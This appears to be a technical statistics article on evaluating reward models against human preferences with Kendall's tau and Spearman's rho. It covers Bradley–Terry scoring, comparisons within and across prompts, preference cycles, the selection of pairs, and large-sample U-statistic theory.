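# Statistical validity of rank correlation for evaluating reward models against human preferences

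## Reward models, human comparisons and rank correlation

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to reflect how much people would like the answer. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judgements because training requires far more judgements than people could supply. In robotics, the reward model scores a stretch of behaviour instead of a text. A common check before relying on a reward model is to have people and the model rank the same items from best to worst, then measure how closely the two rankings agree. Agreement is usually measured with one of two rank correlations, Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho, which both run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

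A rank correlation, such as a tau of 0.6, should be stable, meaning that other prompts, raters or models from the same source would give roughly the same value. It should also help developers predict what they want to know, usually whether a language model trained or filtered with these scores will turn out well. A correlation computed from a very large number of judgements may barely change from sample to sample and still be a poor guide to the results of training.

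### From comparisons to scores

The basic data are preference comparisons, which record which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey written for statisticians, that comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, and the dataset stores the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

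Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects large numbers of human comparisons of language model answers. A visitor types a prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous, randomly chosen models, and votes for one or declares a tie. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a test set from 16,038 of these comparisons, made by 6,120 people in more than 121 languages.

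To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train the whole network on batches of comparisons. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, call the result a scalar reward model. They distinguish it from generative reward models, which are language models that give a verdict as text or through the probabilities of particular words, and from implicit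 reward models, which are language models trained directly on preferences and also used as judges.

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change any of the predicted choices. Since people compare answers to the same prompt, the data do not determine a common zero point across prompts, and an answer that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another. The order of scores within a prompt is meaningful, which is one reason evaluators use rank-based statistics.

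### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model on good examples written by people, then fit a reward model to comparisons, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The last step usually includes a penalty for straying from the starting point. With $\pi$ for the language model in training (the "policy"), $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the version it started from and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the aim is to maximise

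$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions over answers lie apart. The penalty is there because a policy that drifts too far may exploit flaws in the reward model without getting any better. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update, became the dominant algorithm for this step in the early large systems.

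Best-of-n sampling doesn't require the extra training. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used n = 16, while Frick and colleagues went up to 32 and tracked how the true quality of the chosen answer changed as n increased. A larger n raises the chance that the n answers include a good one, but also the chance that they include an answer whose high score is a mistake.

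Best-of-n sampling depends only on which answer the reward model ranks first, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the choice unchanged. RLHF also depends on the gaps between scores. As Liu and colleagues show, the ideal solution of the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely before training, and β is 1. If the better answer scores 1 point higher, the trained model gives it 73% of the time; if it scores 3 points higher, 95%. Two reward models with those gaps order the answers identically, so they have the same tau and rho against any human ranking, and a developer could not use rank correlation to choose between them for training.

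### Accuracy, tau and rho

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. For N comparisons,

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y_{w,i}) > r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. Guessing gives 0.5.

Kendall's tau applies to two orderings of the same n items. It is the share of pairs that both orderings rank the same way minus the share that they rank opposite ways. With C pairs in agreement and D in disagreement, and no ties,

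$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Spearman's rho is the ordinary Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of raw values. If no two items share a rank and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item i, it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose people rank five answers from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the reward model's scores rank the same answers 2, 1, 3, 5, 4.

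| Answer | People's rank | Reward model's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Five answers form ten pairs. The orderings disagree about A and B and about D and E, and agree on the other eight pairs, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The squared rank differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The pairwise accuracy is also 0.8. When every pair has a human verdict and there are no ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, uses this relation to interpret a tau of 0.5 as 75% of pairs in the right order. It describes these as consecutive pairs, although its formula sums over all pairs.

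Tau is 0.6 and rho is 0.8 in the table because they measure different things, so the gap does not show that one coefficient is more lenient towards the reward model. Tau depends on how many pairs the reward model and people order differently, while rho depends on the squared differences between their ranks. If the reward model put the people's favourite third and otherwise kept their order, the ranks would be 3, 1, 2, 4, 5. Two pairs would still disagree, so tau would stay at 0.6, but the squared differences would add up to 6 and rho would drop to 0.7. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) notes in its comparison of the two that rho penalises large displacements more heavily.

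Neither tau nor rho gives extra weight to the top of the list. With the ranks in the table, best-of-five sampling returns answer B, which people ranked second. If the reward model's ranks were instead 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, it would return the answer people ranked first, but tau and rho would still be 0.6 and 0.8.

Choosing the best of several answers is also harder than choosing the better of two. In Zhou and Li's benchmark, the reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy, 70%, put the right answer first among four only 49% of the time. Three independent comparisons at 70% would all succeed about 34% of the time, so the successes evidently tend to occur together. This is unsurprising because the three comparisons share a prompt and a preferred answer, but it means they cannot be treated as independent evidence.

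### Three levels of comparison

Researchers compute rank correlations over answers, language models or reward models. The formulas are the same in each case, but the units being sampled differ. The usual standard errors assume that observations are independent and identically distributed (iid).

At the response level, the items are answers to one prompt. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 instructions with about seven answers each. All the answers to an instruction came from a single language model, so that differences in general writing quality would not affect the result. Annotators, or a script where one existed, checked each answer against the instruction's constraints, such as length, format or tone. One answer ranked above another only if it met every constraint that the other met and at least one more. Wen and colleagues then calculated a version of tau that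 allows for ties for each instruction. The best dedicated reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 0.133. On a separate task, in which the judge was given the constraints and checked them one by one, Gemini-3-Pro reached 0.609 and human annotators 0.755.

Each instruction yields one tau here, so the sample size is 842, even though the instructions contain thousands of pairs. A single tau is a coarse measurement because with five answers and no ties it can take only eleven values. Averaging over prompts makes the result usable. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses the same scheme with five answers per prompt, but there the reward model supplies the target ordering and a trained language model is evaluated.

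The average still depends on which answers were used. The Skywork model that scored 0.133 also ranked first in the RewardBench 2 table, with an average score of 84.1 out of 100.

Some studies pool their items instead. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) treats each of 1,000 human-rated test instances as one observation and reports a rho of 0.42 when its robot reward model scored instances singly and 0.55 when it scored them in pairs. Pooling makes sense if scores from different tasks share a scale, which Bradley–Terry training alone does not ensure.

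At the system level, each observation is a whole language model. Frick and colleagues had each reward model judge the same pairs of answers as the human voters in their Chatbot Arena data, which covered 20 language models. The reward model's choices give one ranking of the 20 models, the human votes give another, and tau and rho measure how well the two rankings agree. Collecting more votes makes each model's place in the ranking more precise, but the sample size remains 20.

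| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Tau over 20 models | Rho over 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The difference in tau between the first two rows amounts to two of the 190 pairs that twenty models form, but Athene leads by ten percentage points in accuracy. A judge that is wrong about many single answers can still rank the models well if its mistakes fall evenly on all of them, because each model appears in about 1,600 comparisons and the errors largely cancel. Systematic errors do not cancel. NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that favours longer answers, agrees with more individual votes than the Skywork model does but ranks the language models far worse. The system-level figure is the relevant one for comparing chatbots. However, RLHF and best-of-n sampling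 apply the reward model to different answers from the same language model, where this cancelling does not help.

At the reward-model level, researchers rank the reward models themselves, once by benchmark score and once by downstream performance, meaning how well a policy does when each reward model is used to train it or select its answers. A high correlation between the two rankings would let developers skip the expensive downstream test. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, uses Spearman's rho this way, with best-of-16 sampling as the downstream test.

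Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested six reward models on how well they pick the answer that suits a particular user, then correlated the models' benchmark ranks with their downstream ranks. They obtained a rho of 0.257 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.371 for PPO, and concluded that benchmark accuracy faithfully predicts results in practice. With only six models, random rankings would give a rho of 0.257 or more about one time in three. Both correlations also depend heavily on one model, InternLM2-1.8B, which came last on the benchmark but second in both downstream tests. Without it, the published scores give a rho of 0.7 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.9 for PPO.

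Ma and colleagues defend their rankings with confidence intervals of about ±3 percentage points for each accuracy, computed from 767 to 1,074 comparisons per subject area. Those intervals reflect how precisely they measured each of the six models, but not how the results might change with six different models, which is the uncertainty that matters when applying the result to a new reward model. Even the order of the six is uncertain, since third and fourth place on the benchmark are 0.1 percentage points apart.

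Larger samples are possible at this level. Malik and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results for 113 reward models, using the scores rather than their ranks. They trained many of these models themselves, varying the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the underlying language model and the mix of comparisons. Reward models that share an underlying language model and most of their training data resemble one another, so these 113 provide less information than 113 unrelated models would.

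## What a rank correlation means when people only choose between two answers

Human preference data seldom contain a full ranking of the answers to a prompt. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out that an answer is typically compared only once. Researchers can still compute a rank correlation for each prompt, but with two answers it can take only two values.

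### One pair per prompt

Suppose there are no ties. Two answers form a single pair, so Kendall's tau is 1 if the reward model scores the preferred answer higher and −1 if it does not. Spearman's rho takes the same values. When the two rankings match, both rank differences are zero and rho is 1. When they are opposite, each squared difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 − (6 × 2)/(2 × 3) = −1. If the pairwise accuracy is A, a share A of the prompts scores 1 and the rest score −1, so the average over prompts is

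$$\bar\tau = \bar\rho = A - (1 - A) = 2A - 1.$$

The average coefficient therefore contains no information beyond the accuracy. Its standard error is twice the binomial one:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar\tau) = 2\,\mathrm{SE}(A) = 2\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}}.$$

If a reward model is right on 70% of 2,000 independent comparisons, tau is 1 on 1,400 prompts and −1 on the other 600, which averages to 0.40. The standard error is 0.010 for accuracy and 0.020 for tau, so the approximate 95% intervals are 68% to 72% and 0.36 to 0.44. Tests against guessing also agree, because accuracy is 19.5 standard errors above 0.5 and tau is 19.5 standard errors above 0. Reporting tau alongside accuracy therefore adds no information.

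The identity also helps in comparing accuracy on single votes with rank correlation across language models. Athene-RM-70B ranked 20 language models with a tau of 0.82 in the Chatbot Arena data, but its 66.6% accuracy on single votes corresponds to a tau of only 0.33.

When some prompts have more than two answers, the average tau and the overall accuracy can differ, because tau is averaged over prompts and accuracy over pairs. Suppose one prompt has seven answers, which form 21 pairs, and another has two. If the reward model orders the seven perfectly and gets the single pair wrong, it is right on 21 of 22 pairs, or 95%. But the two taus are 1 and −1, so their average is zero.

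### Scores from different prompts

One way to avoid coefficients that can only be 1 or −1 is to pool the answers to all prompts into one list and compute a single rho. But comparisons within prompts don't determine each prompt's zero point. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove in *Poolwise* that adding a different constant to each prompt's scores leaves the Bradley–Terry training loss, the pairwise accuracy and every within-prompt ranking unchanged. Adding these constants can, however, change the pooled ranking and therefore rho.

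In the table below, people rated two answers to each of three prompts, with 6 as the best rating. Model 2's scores are model 1's scores with 4 points subtracted on the first prompt and 4 points added on the third.

| Answer | Human rating | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, first | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Prompt 1, second | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Prompt 2, first | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
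| Prompt 2, second | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Prompt 3, first | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt 3, second | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pooled rho | | 1 | −0.83 | 0.83 |

Models 1 and 2 would select the same answers in best-of-n sampling. They would also lead to the same ideal policy in RLHF, because a constant shared by all answers to a prompt cancels when the answers' probabilities are made to add up to 1. Yet one model has a pooled rho of 1 and the other has −0.83. Model 3 gets every choice wrong but has a pooled rho of 0.83.

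Without ratings, a researcher might code each preferred answer as 1 and each rejected answer as 0, but the constants still affect the correlation. If a reward model scores every preferred answer exactly 1 point above the rejected one, the Pearson correlation between its scores and these codes is 1 when all prompts have the same average score. It falls to 0.24 when the prompt averages have a standard deviation of 2.

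The gap also appears in real data. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and compared the scores with reference scores supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so the overall correlation mostly reflected agreement about which prompts had good answers. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. It fell short partly because the judge gave many answers the same score.

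Differences between prompts may still be informative. Bradley–Terry training leaves the constants free, but a trained network has to produce some. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether these help on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled all the answers and kept the 30% with the highest scores, as a developer might when filtering training data. Then they subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately generated answers to the same prompt. This didn't change the order of answers within any prompt, but the average human rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six main reward models, so the raw scores had evidently helped to identify prompts with better answers.

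On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variation in human ratings but 34% to 64% of the variation in the same six models' scores. A pooled rho there would depend heavily on differences between prompts that the human ratings barely reflect. A pooled measure is appropriate for decisions that compare answers across prompts, such as filtering a dataset, provided that people rated the answers on a common scale. Pooled measures and within-prompt accuracy are poor substitutes for each other. In one of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's training experiments, the model with the higher within-prompt accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%) selected answers that people had rated 0.12 points lower.

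Sun and colleagues propose that annotators also compare answers to different prompts. They see no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to answers to the same prompt, since the Bradley–Terry model was designed for players who meet at random. If enough of these comparisons link the prompts together, only one constant remains free for the whole dataset.

They tested the idea with six language models and 40,000 labels per setup, using an existing reward model with added noise as the annotator. Reward models trained on pairs of answers to different prompts chose better answers in best-of-500 sampling than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The benefit was greatest when the two answers to a prompt were similar in quality, and it shrank when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten answers.

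These results support collecting comparisons across prompts, but they don't justify pooling scores across prompts when the reward model was trained without such comparisons. The experiments used only a simulated annotator, which already had a single scale for all prompts. A person may find it much harder to say whether a decent recipe is better than a slightly flawed proof. Best-of-500 sampling measures choices between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't test whether scores are comparable between prompts.

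### Majority preferences that form a cycle

Tau and rho compare two orderings, but human preferences may not form an ordering. Suppose three people rank three answers. The first person's order is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but the majority preferences are intransitive because they form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle.

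No ordering agrees with all three majorities. Whichever answer comes first, a majority prefers one of the others to it. Since a reward model gives each answer a single score, it must disagree with at least one majority. The order A, B, C gets A over B and B over C right and gets only the third pair wrong, so the highest possible tau is

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{2 - 1}{3} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The ceiling is even lower if the evaluator compares the reward model with individual votes instead of majorities. *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings* (George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) uses the same cycle and gives 4/3 as the lowest expected number of disagreements over the three pairs. This is 1/3 for each of the two pairs ranked as the majority prefers, plus 2/3 for the third. The best possible accuracy is therefore 5/9, or 56%, and the best tau is 1/9. If two-thirds majorities had formed a consistent order, the best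 accuracy would have been 67% and the best tau 1/3.

For a set of prompts with three answers each, of which a share p are cyclic, the highest possible average tau against the majorities is

$$\frac{p}{3} + (1 - p) = 1 - \frac{2p}{3}.$$

If 5% of prompts were cyclic, the ceiling would be 0.97. Cycles alone would hold the average down to 0.40 only if 90% of prompts were cyclic. A cycle needs at least three answers, so data with two answers per prompt has no such ceiling and cannot show how common cycles are.

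### How common cycles are

The theoretical case for expecting cycles relies on people disagreeing. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if each labeller ranks the answers at random, the probability of a cycle among them approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. With three labellers and three answers, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings are cyclic, or one in 18, so the highest achievable average tau would be 0.96. Random ranking is also a strong assumption because it rules out shared taste. And a long list of answers may contain a cycle even though some ordering agrees with nearly all the majorities.

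Most of the human evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where the items are language models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports a cycle of three models, gpt4all-13b-snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and chatglm-6b, in 33,000 conversations covering 20 models. That averages about 170 conversations per pair, few enough for chance to reverse a close contest. If all three contests were coin flips, they would form a cycle a quarter of the time. *Game Arena* (2026) illustrates the effect with eight language models playing Werewolf. Samples of 1,000 games contained two cycles on average, while the full dataset contained none.

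A more sensitive test uses the sizes of the majorities. If $p$ is the probability that one model beats another, the Bradley–Terry model makes the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal to the difference between their scores, so the log-odds must add up to zero around any loop of models. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) applied this test to 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, keeping only pairs with at least 100 votes after dropping ties. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of their total squared size. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and a share as high as 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The excess was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

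This rejects the Bradley–Terry model without showing that preferences are cyclic. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) notes that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive. In an example of Xing's, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. All three majorities fit the order A, B, C. The log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2, but a consistent set of scores would require the log-odds for A over C to be 0.4 + 2 = 2.4.

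The example also shows how a poor fit can lower tau even without a cycle. If people compare all three pairs equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the Bradley–Terry model puts B first. The fitted order B, A, C has a tau of 1/3 with the majorities, while A, B, C would have a tau of 1. In *Ranking Unraveled* (2024), the Bradley–Terry ranking preserved the order of 77% of Chatbot Arena triples in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third. The other 23% are not necessarily cycles, since they may be like this example.

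In practice the misfit is small. Xing estimated that using the best single set of scores loses 0.0034 bits per vote, much of it sampling noise, and no individual cycle stood out. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied a much larger set of 1.8 million votes on 129 models and found that contests between versions of the same model were more one-sided than the scores implied. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. This may be because versions of the same model share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so votes between them depend on the few ways they differ.

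Errors of this kind make a majority larger without reversing it. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for them, the new leaderboard had a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the old one, and no language model moved more than three places. They also tried statistical models that can represent cycles. These improved predictions of new votes by at most about 0.02%, and did worse on pairs of language models absent from their training data. This is the best evidence that cycles are too rare to matter for ranking language models.

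It is weaker evidence about individual answers, because a language model's win rate averages over many prompts and voters, so cycles on particular prompts could cancel out. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) expects cycles mainly among near ties, on subjective tasks, and where groups of annotators disagree. Its data-building procedure corrects or down-weights labels that create cycles, so the finished dataset would understate how often they occurred. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences existed at the time. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) had to construct one by changing the criterion from pair to pair, for instance judging A against B on honesty and B against C on helpfulness.

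Cycles are easier to find in the judgements of language models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, found at least one cycle in 64% of GPT-4o's sets of judgements on ten answers to a programming problem. A set counted if even one of its 120 triples was inconsistent. The ceiling on tau depends on how often people's preferences are cyclic, which this figure doesn't measure.

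The rate of cycles in human preferences between individual answers is unknown, but it would have to be very high to explain the low taus that reward models often get. Inaccurate reward models and random errors in the labels are more likely explanations.

### The choice of pairs

People rarely compare every possible pair of answers. Let $w_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that involve answers i and j, and $a_{ij}$ the probability that the reward model agrees with a person about them. The expected accuracy is

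$$A = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i<j} w_{ij} = 1.$$

Tau for a complete ranking weights every pair equally. With partial data, the weights depend on which pairs were chosen, so 2A − 1 depends on both the reward model and that choice.

The same judge gets a higher tau on a test set with more easy pairs. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 scored answers one at a time and also compared them in pairs. Among pairs it had scored equally, its comparisons were 66.3% accurate when the reference scores were close and 94.1% accurate when they were far apart. Its tau would therefore be 0.33 on a test set of only close pairs, 0.60 on an even mixture of the two kinds, and 0.88 on only far-apart pairs. The study's 7,000 pairs included 500 that set an ordinary answer against a deliberately unhelpful one. Landesberg acknowledges that the judge was almost always right on these, which inflated the overall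 results.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to leave out close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two answers and said whether their choice was much better or only slightly better. When ten of them repeated some of their judgements three days later, they chose the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first said "much better" and 58.6% of the time if they had said "slightly better", so the researchers tested models only on the "much better" pairs. The difference is uncertain because there were only 75 repeated comparisons. Leaving out the "slightly better" pairs probably removes some unreliable labels, but it also removes the cases in which a reward model has to make fine distinctions, so the resulting accuracy applies only to clear preferences.

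Best-of-n sampling involves many such distinctions because all the answers come from one language model. Sun and colleagues found that two answers drawn at random from the same model differed in score by about as much, on average, as the two middle-ranked answers out of ten. A benchmark that pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's tends to overstate how well a reward model can choose among answers from either model alone.

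Missing pairs can also hide a cycle. If people in the three-answer example never compare B with C, the order C, A, B agrees with both remaining majorities, so tau over the compared pairs is 1. If they also compared B with C, the same order would have a tau of 1/3.

The human ranking that evaluators use as the standard for a system-level tau can depend on how often people compare each pair. In Xing's example, the Bradley–Terry model ranked B first because B won so heavily against C. If people compared B with C only a quarter as often as the other pairs, the model would rank A first, even though their preferences were the same. George and Dimitrakakis prove that an arbitrarily small change in the win probabilities can also completely reverse the ranking that best fits the votes when those probabilities are all near 50%.

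An evaluator who knows how the pairs were chosen can correct for easy pairs by reporting accuracy separately for close and wide gaps. The evaluator can then weight the results to match the intended use. With Landesberg's two figures, an even mixture gives an accuracy of 80%. If 90% of the pairs in actual use were close, the expected accuracy would be 69% and tau would fall from 0.60 to 0.38. This calculation requires a measure of the gap, such as ratings or repeated votes, which a dataset with one vote per pair lacks.

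## Large-sample theory of Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Suppose an evaluator computes tau over 200 rated answers and gets 0.42. Another 200 answers from the same source would give a somewhat different value, and the standard error describes how large the difference is likely to be. The binomial formula gives the standard error for accuracy on independent comparisons, but the pairs used to compute tau are not independent. The 200 answers form 19,900 pairs, and each answer appears in 199 of them, so one badly scored answer can put many pairs in the wrong order. Treating the pairs as independent would make tau look far more precise than it is.

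Wassily Hoeffding solved this problem in 1948 with a general theory of U-statistics, his name for averages over pairs, triples or larger groups. The theory is useful when a study computes one coefficient over many items that share a scale, such as 20 language models or a large set of rated answers. A study that averages a separate tau for each prompt can instead use the ordinary standard error of a mean.

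### From pairs to items

Draw an item at random and call the reward model's score $X$ and the human rating $Y$. Draw a second item independently and call its values $X'$ and $Y'$. The sign function, sgn, returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Tau in the whole population is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sgn}(X-X')\,\mathrm{sgn}(Y-Y')\big].$$

The product is 1 when scores and ratings put the two items in the same order and −1 when they put them in opposite orders. Sample tau is the average of this product over all pairs in the sample:

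$$\hat\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sgn}(X_i-X_j)\,\mathrm{sgn}(Y_i-Y_j).$$

Sample tau is therefore a U-statistic of order 2, with the product inside the sum as its kernel. The kernel has expected value $\tau$ for every pair, so sample tau is unbiased at any sample size.

Hoeffding's key step was to replace the average over pairs with an average over items. Take an item with score $x$ and rating $y$, and compare it with every item in the population. The share of these comparisons in which scores and ratings agree, minus the share in which they disagree, is the item's own tau. Subtracting the overall tau gives

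$$k_1(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sgn}(x-X)\,\mathrm{sgn}(y-Y)\big] - \tau.$$

Without ties, this becomes

$$k_1(x,y) = 4F_{XY}(x,y) - 2F_X(x) - 2F_Y(y) + 1 - \tau,$$

where $F_X(x)$ is the share of items with a score of at most $x$, $F_Y(y)$ is the share with a rating of at most $y$, and $F_{XY}(x,y)$ is the share that satisfies both conditions. The formula comes from counting the items that lie below the chosen one on both measures, above it on both, or below on one and above on the other.

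In the earlier example with five answers, people's ranks were 1 to 5 and the reward model's were 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Answer C is in the right order relative to all four others, so its own tau is 1. Each other answer is in the right order relative to three and the wrong order relative to one, so its own tau is 0.5. The five values average 0.6, which is the tau of the whole list.

Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2026), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, write Hoeffding's decomposition in a form that shows only the leading term:

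$$\hat\tau = \tau + \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_1(X_i,Y_i) + R_n.$$

The factor of 2 appears because every pair contains two items. Each term in the sum depends on a single item, so if the items are independent, the terms are too. The sum term is typically of size $1/\sqrt n$, while the remainder $R_n$ is of size $1/n$. Quadrupling the number of items therefore halves the typical size of the sum term but divides the remainder by four, and in a large sample the remainder hardly matters. What is left is an ordinary average of independent terms with mean zero, and the central limit theorem gives

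$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\tau - \tau) \to N\big(0,\; 4\,\mathbb{E}[k_1(X,Y)^2]\big).$$

The standard error of tau is thus about twice the standard deviation of the items' own taus, divided by $\sqrt n$. If that standard deviation is 0.3, the standard error is 0.042 with 200 items and 0.021 with 800.

The theorem doesn't specify how large $n$ must be. Berry–Esseen bounds help because they limit how far a statistic's distribution can be from the normal distribution at a given sample size. *Asymptotic relative efficiency of the Kendall and Spearman correlation statistics* (2022) notes that the versions of these bounds for U-statistics apply directly to tau.

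### Rho compares three items

Spearman's rho needs a third item, with values $X''$ and $Y''$. For continuous data, the population value is the Pearson correlation between $F_X(X)$ and $F_Y(Y)$, which are each item's positions in the two orderings. It also equals

$$\rho = 3\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sgn}(X-X')\,\mathrm{sgn}(Y-Y'')\big].$$

This expression compares an item's score with that of a second item and its rating with that of a third. Averaging over the ways to assign three items to these roles gives a symmetric kernel, and averaging that kernel over all triples in a sample gives a U-statistic of order 3, $\tilde\rho$. The rho that software reports differs slightly from it. With the usual formula and no ties,

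$$\hat\rho = \frac{n-2}{n+1}\,\tilde\rho + \frac{3}{n+1}\,\hat\tau.$$

In the five-answer example, $\tilde\rho$ is 1 and tau is 0.6. Each has a weight of one half, which gives the rho of 0.8 found earlier. The weight on tau falls to 14% with 20 items and 0.3% with 1,000.

*An Exponential Inequality for U-Statistics under Mixing Conditions* (2016) states that rho is not a U-statistic, whereas *Asymptotic relative efficiency of the Kendall and Spearman correlation statistics* calls it one with a kernel that depends on $n$. The difference is only one of definition, since the weights above change with the sample size. In large samples $\hat\rho$ and $\tilde\rho$ have the same distribution, and Hoeffding's argument gives

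$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\rho - \rho) \to N\big(0,\; 9\,\mathbb{E}[k_1^{(\rho)}(X,Y)^2]\big).$$

The constant is 9 rather than 4 because it is the square of the number of items in the kernel. The function for rho, again without ties, is

$$k_1^{(\rho)}(x,y) = 4\big(\mathbb{E}[F_{XY}(x,Y)] + \mathbb{E}[F_{XY}(X,y)] + F_X(x)F_Y(y) - F_X(x) - F_Y(y)\big) + 1 - \rho.$$

It measures how far the expected kernel departs from $\rho$ when one of the three items has score $x$ and rating $y$. The two expectations cover the triples in which only that item's score, or only its rating, is compared with another item's.

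### Which assumptions matter

| Condition | Needed? | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Independent items from one distribution (iid) | Yes | Makes the $k_1$ terms independent, with a common variance |
| Non-degenerate leading term | Yes | Ensures that $k_1$ varies between items, so that the sum outweighs the remainder |
| Finite means and variances of the scores | No | The kernels use only signs, which are bounded |
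| Normally distributed scores or ratings | No | The limit is normal whatever the shape of the data |
| Continuous data, without ties | Only for the constants 4/9 and 1 | Fixes the variances when scores and ratings are independent |

The iid condition is the hardest one for preference data to meet. It fails if, for example, many ratings come from the same person or many answers belong to the same prompt. It also requires the items to be a sample from a population, which only loosely describes 20 language models chosen for a leaderboard.

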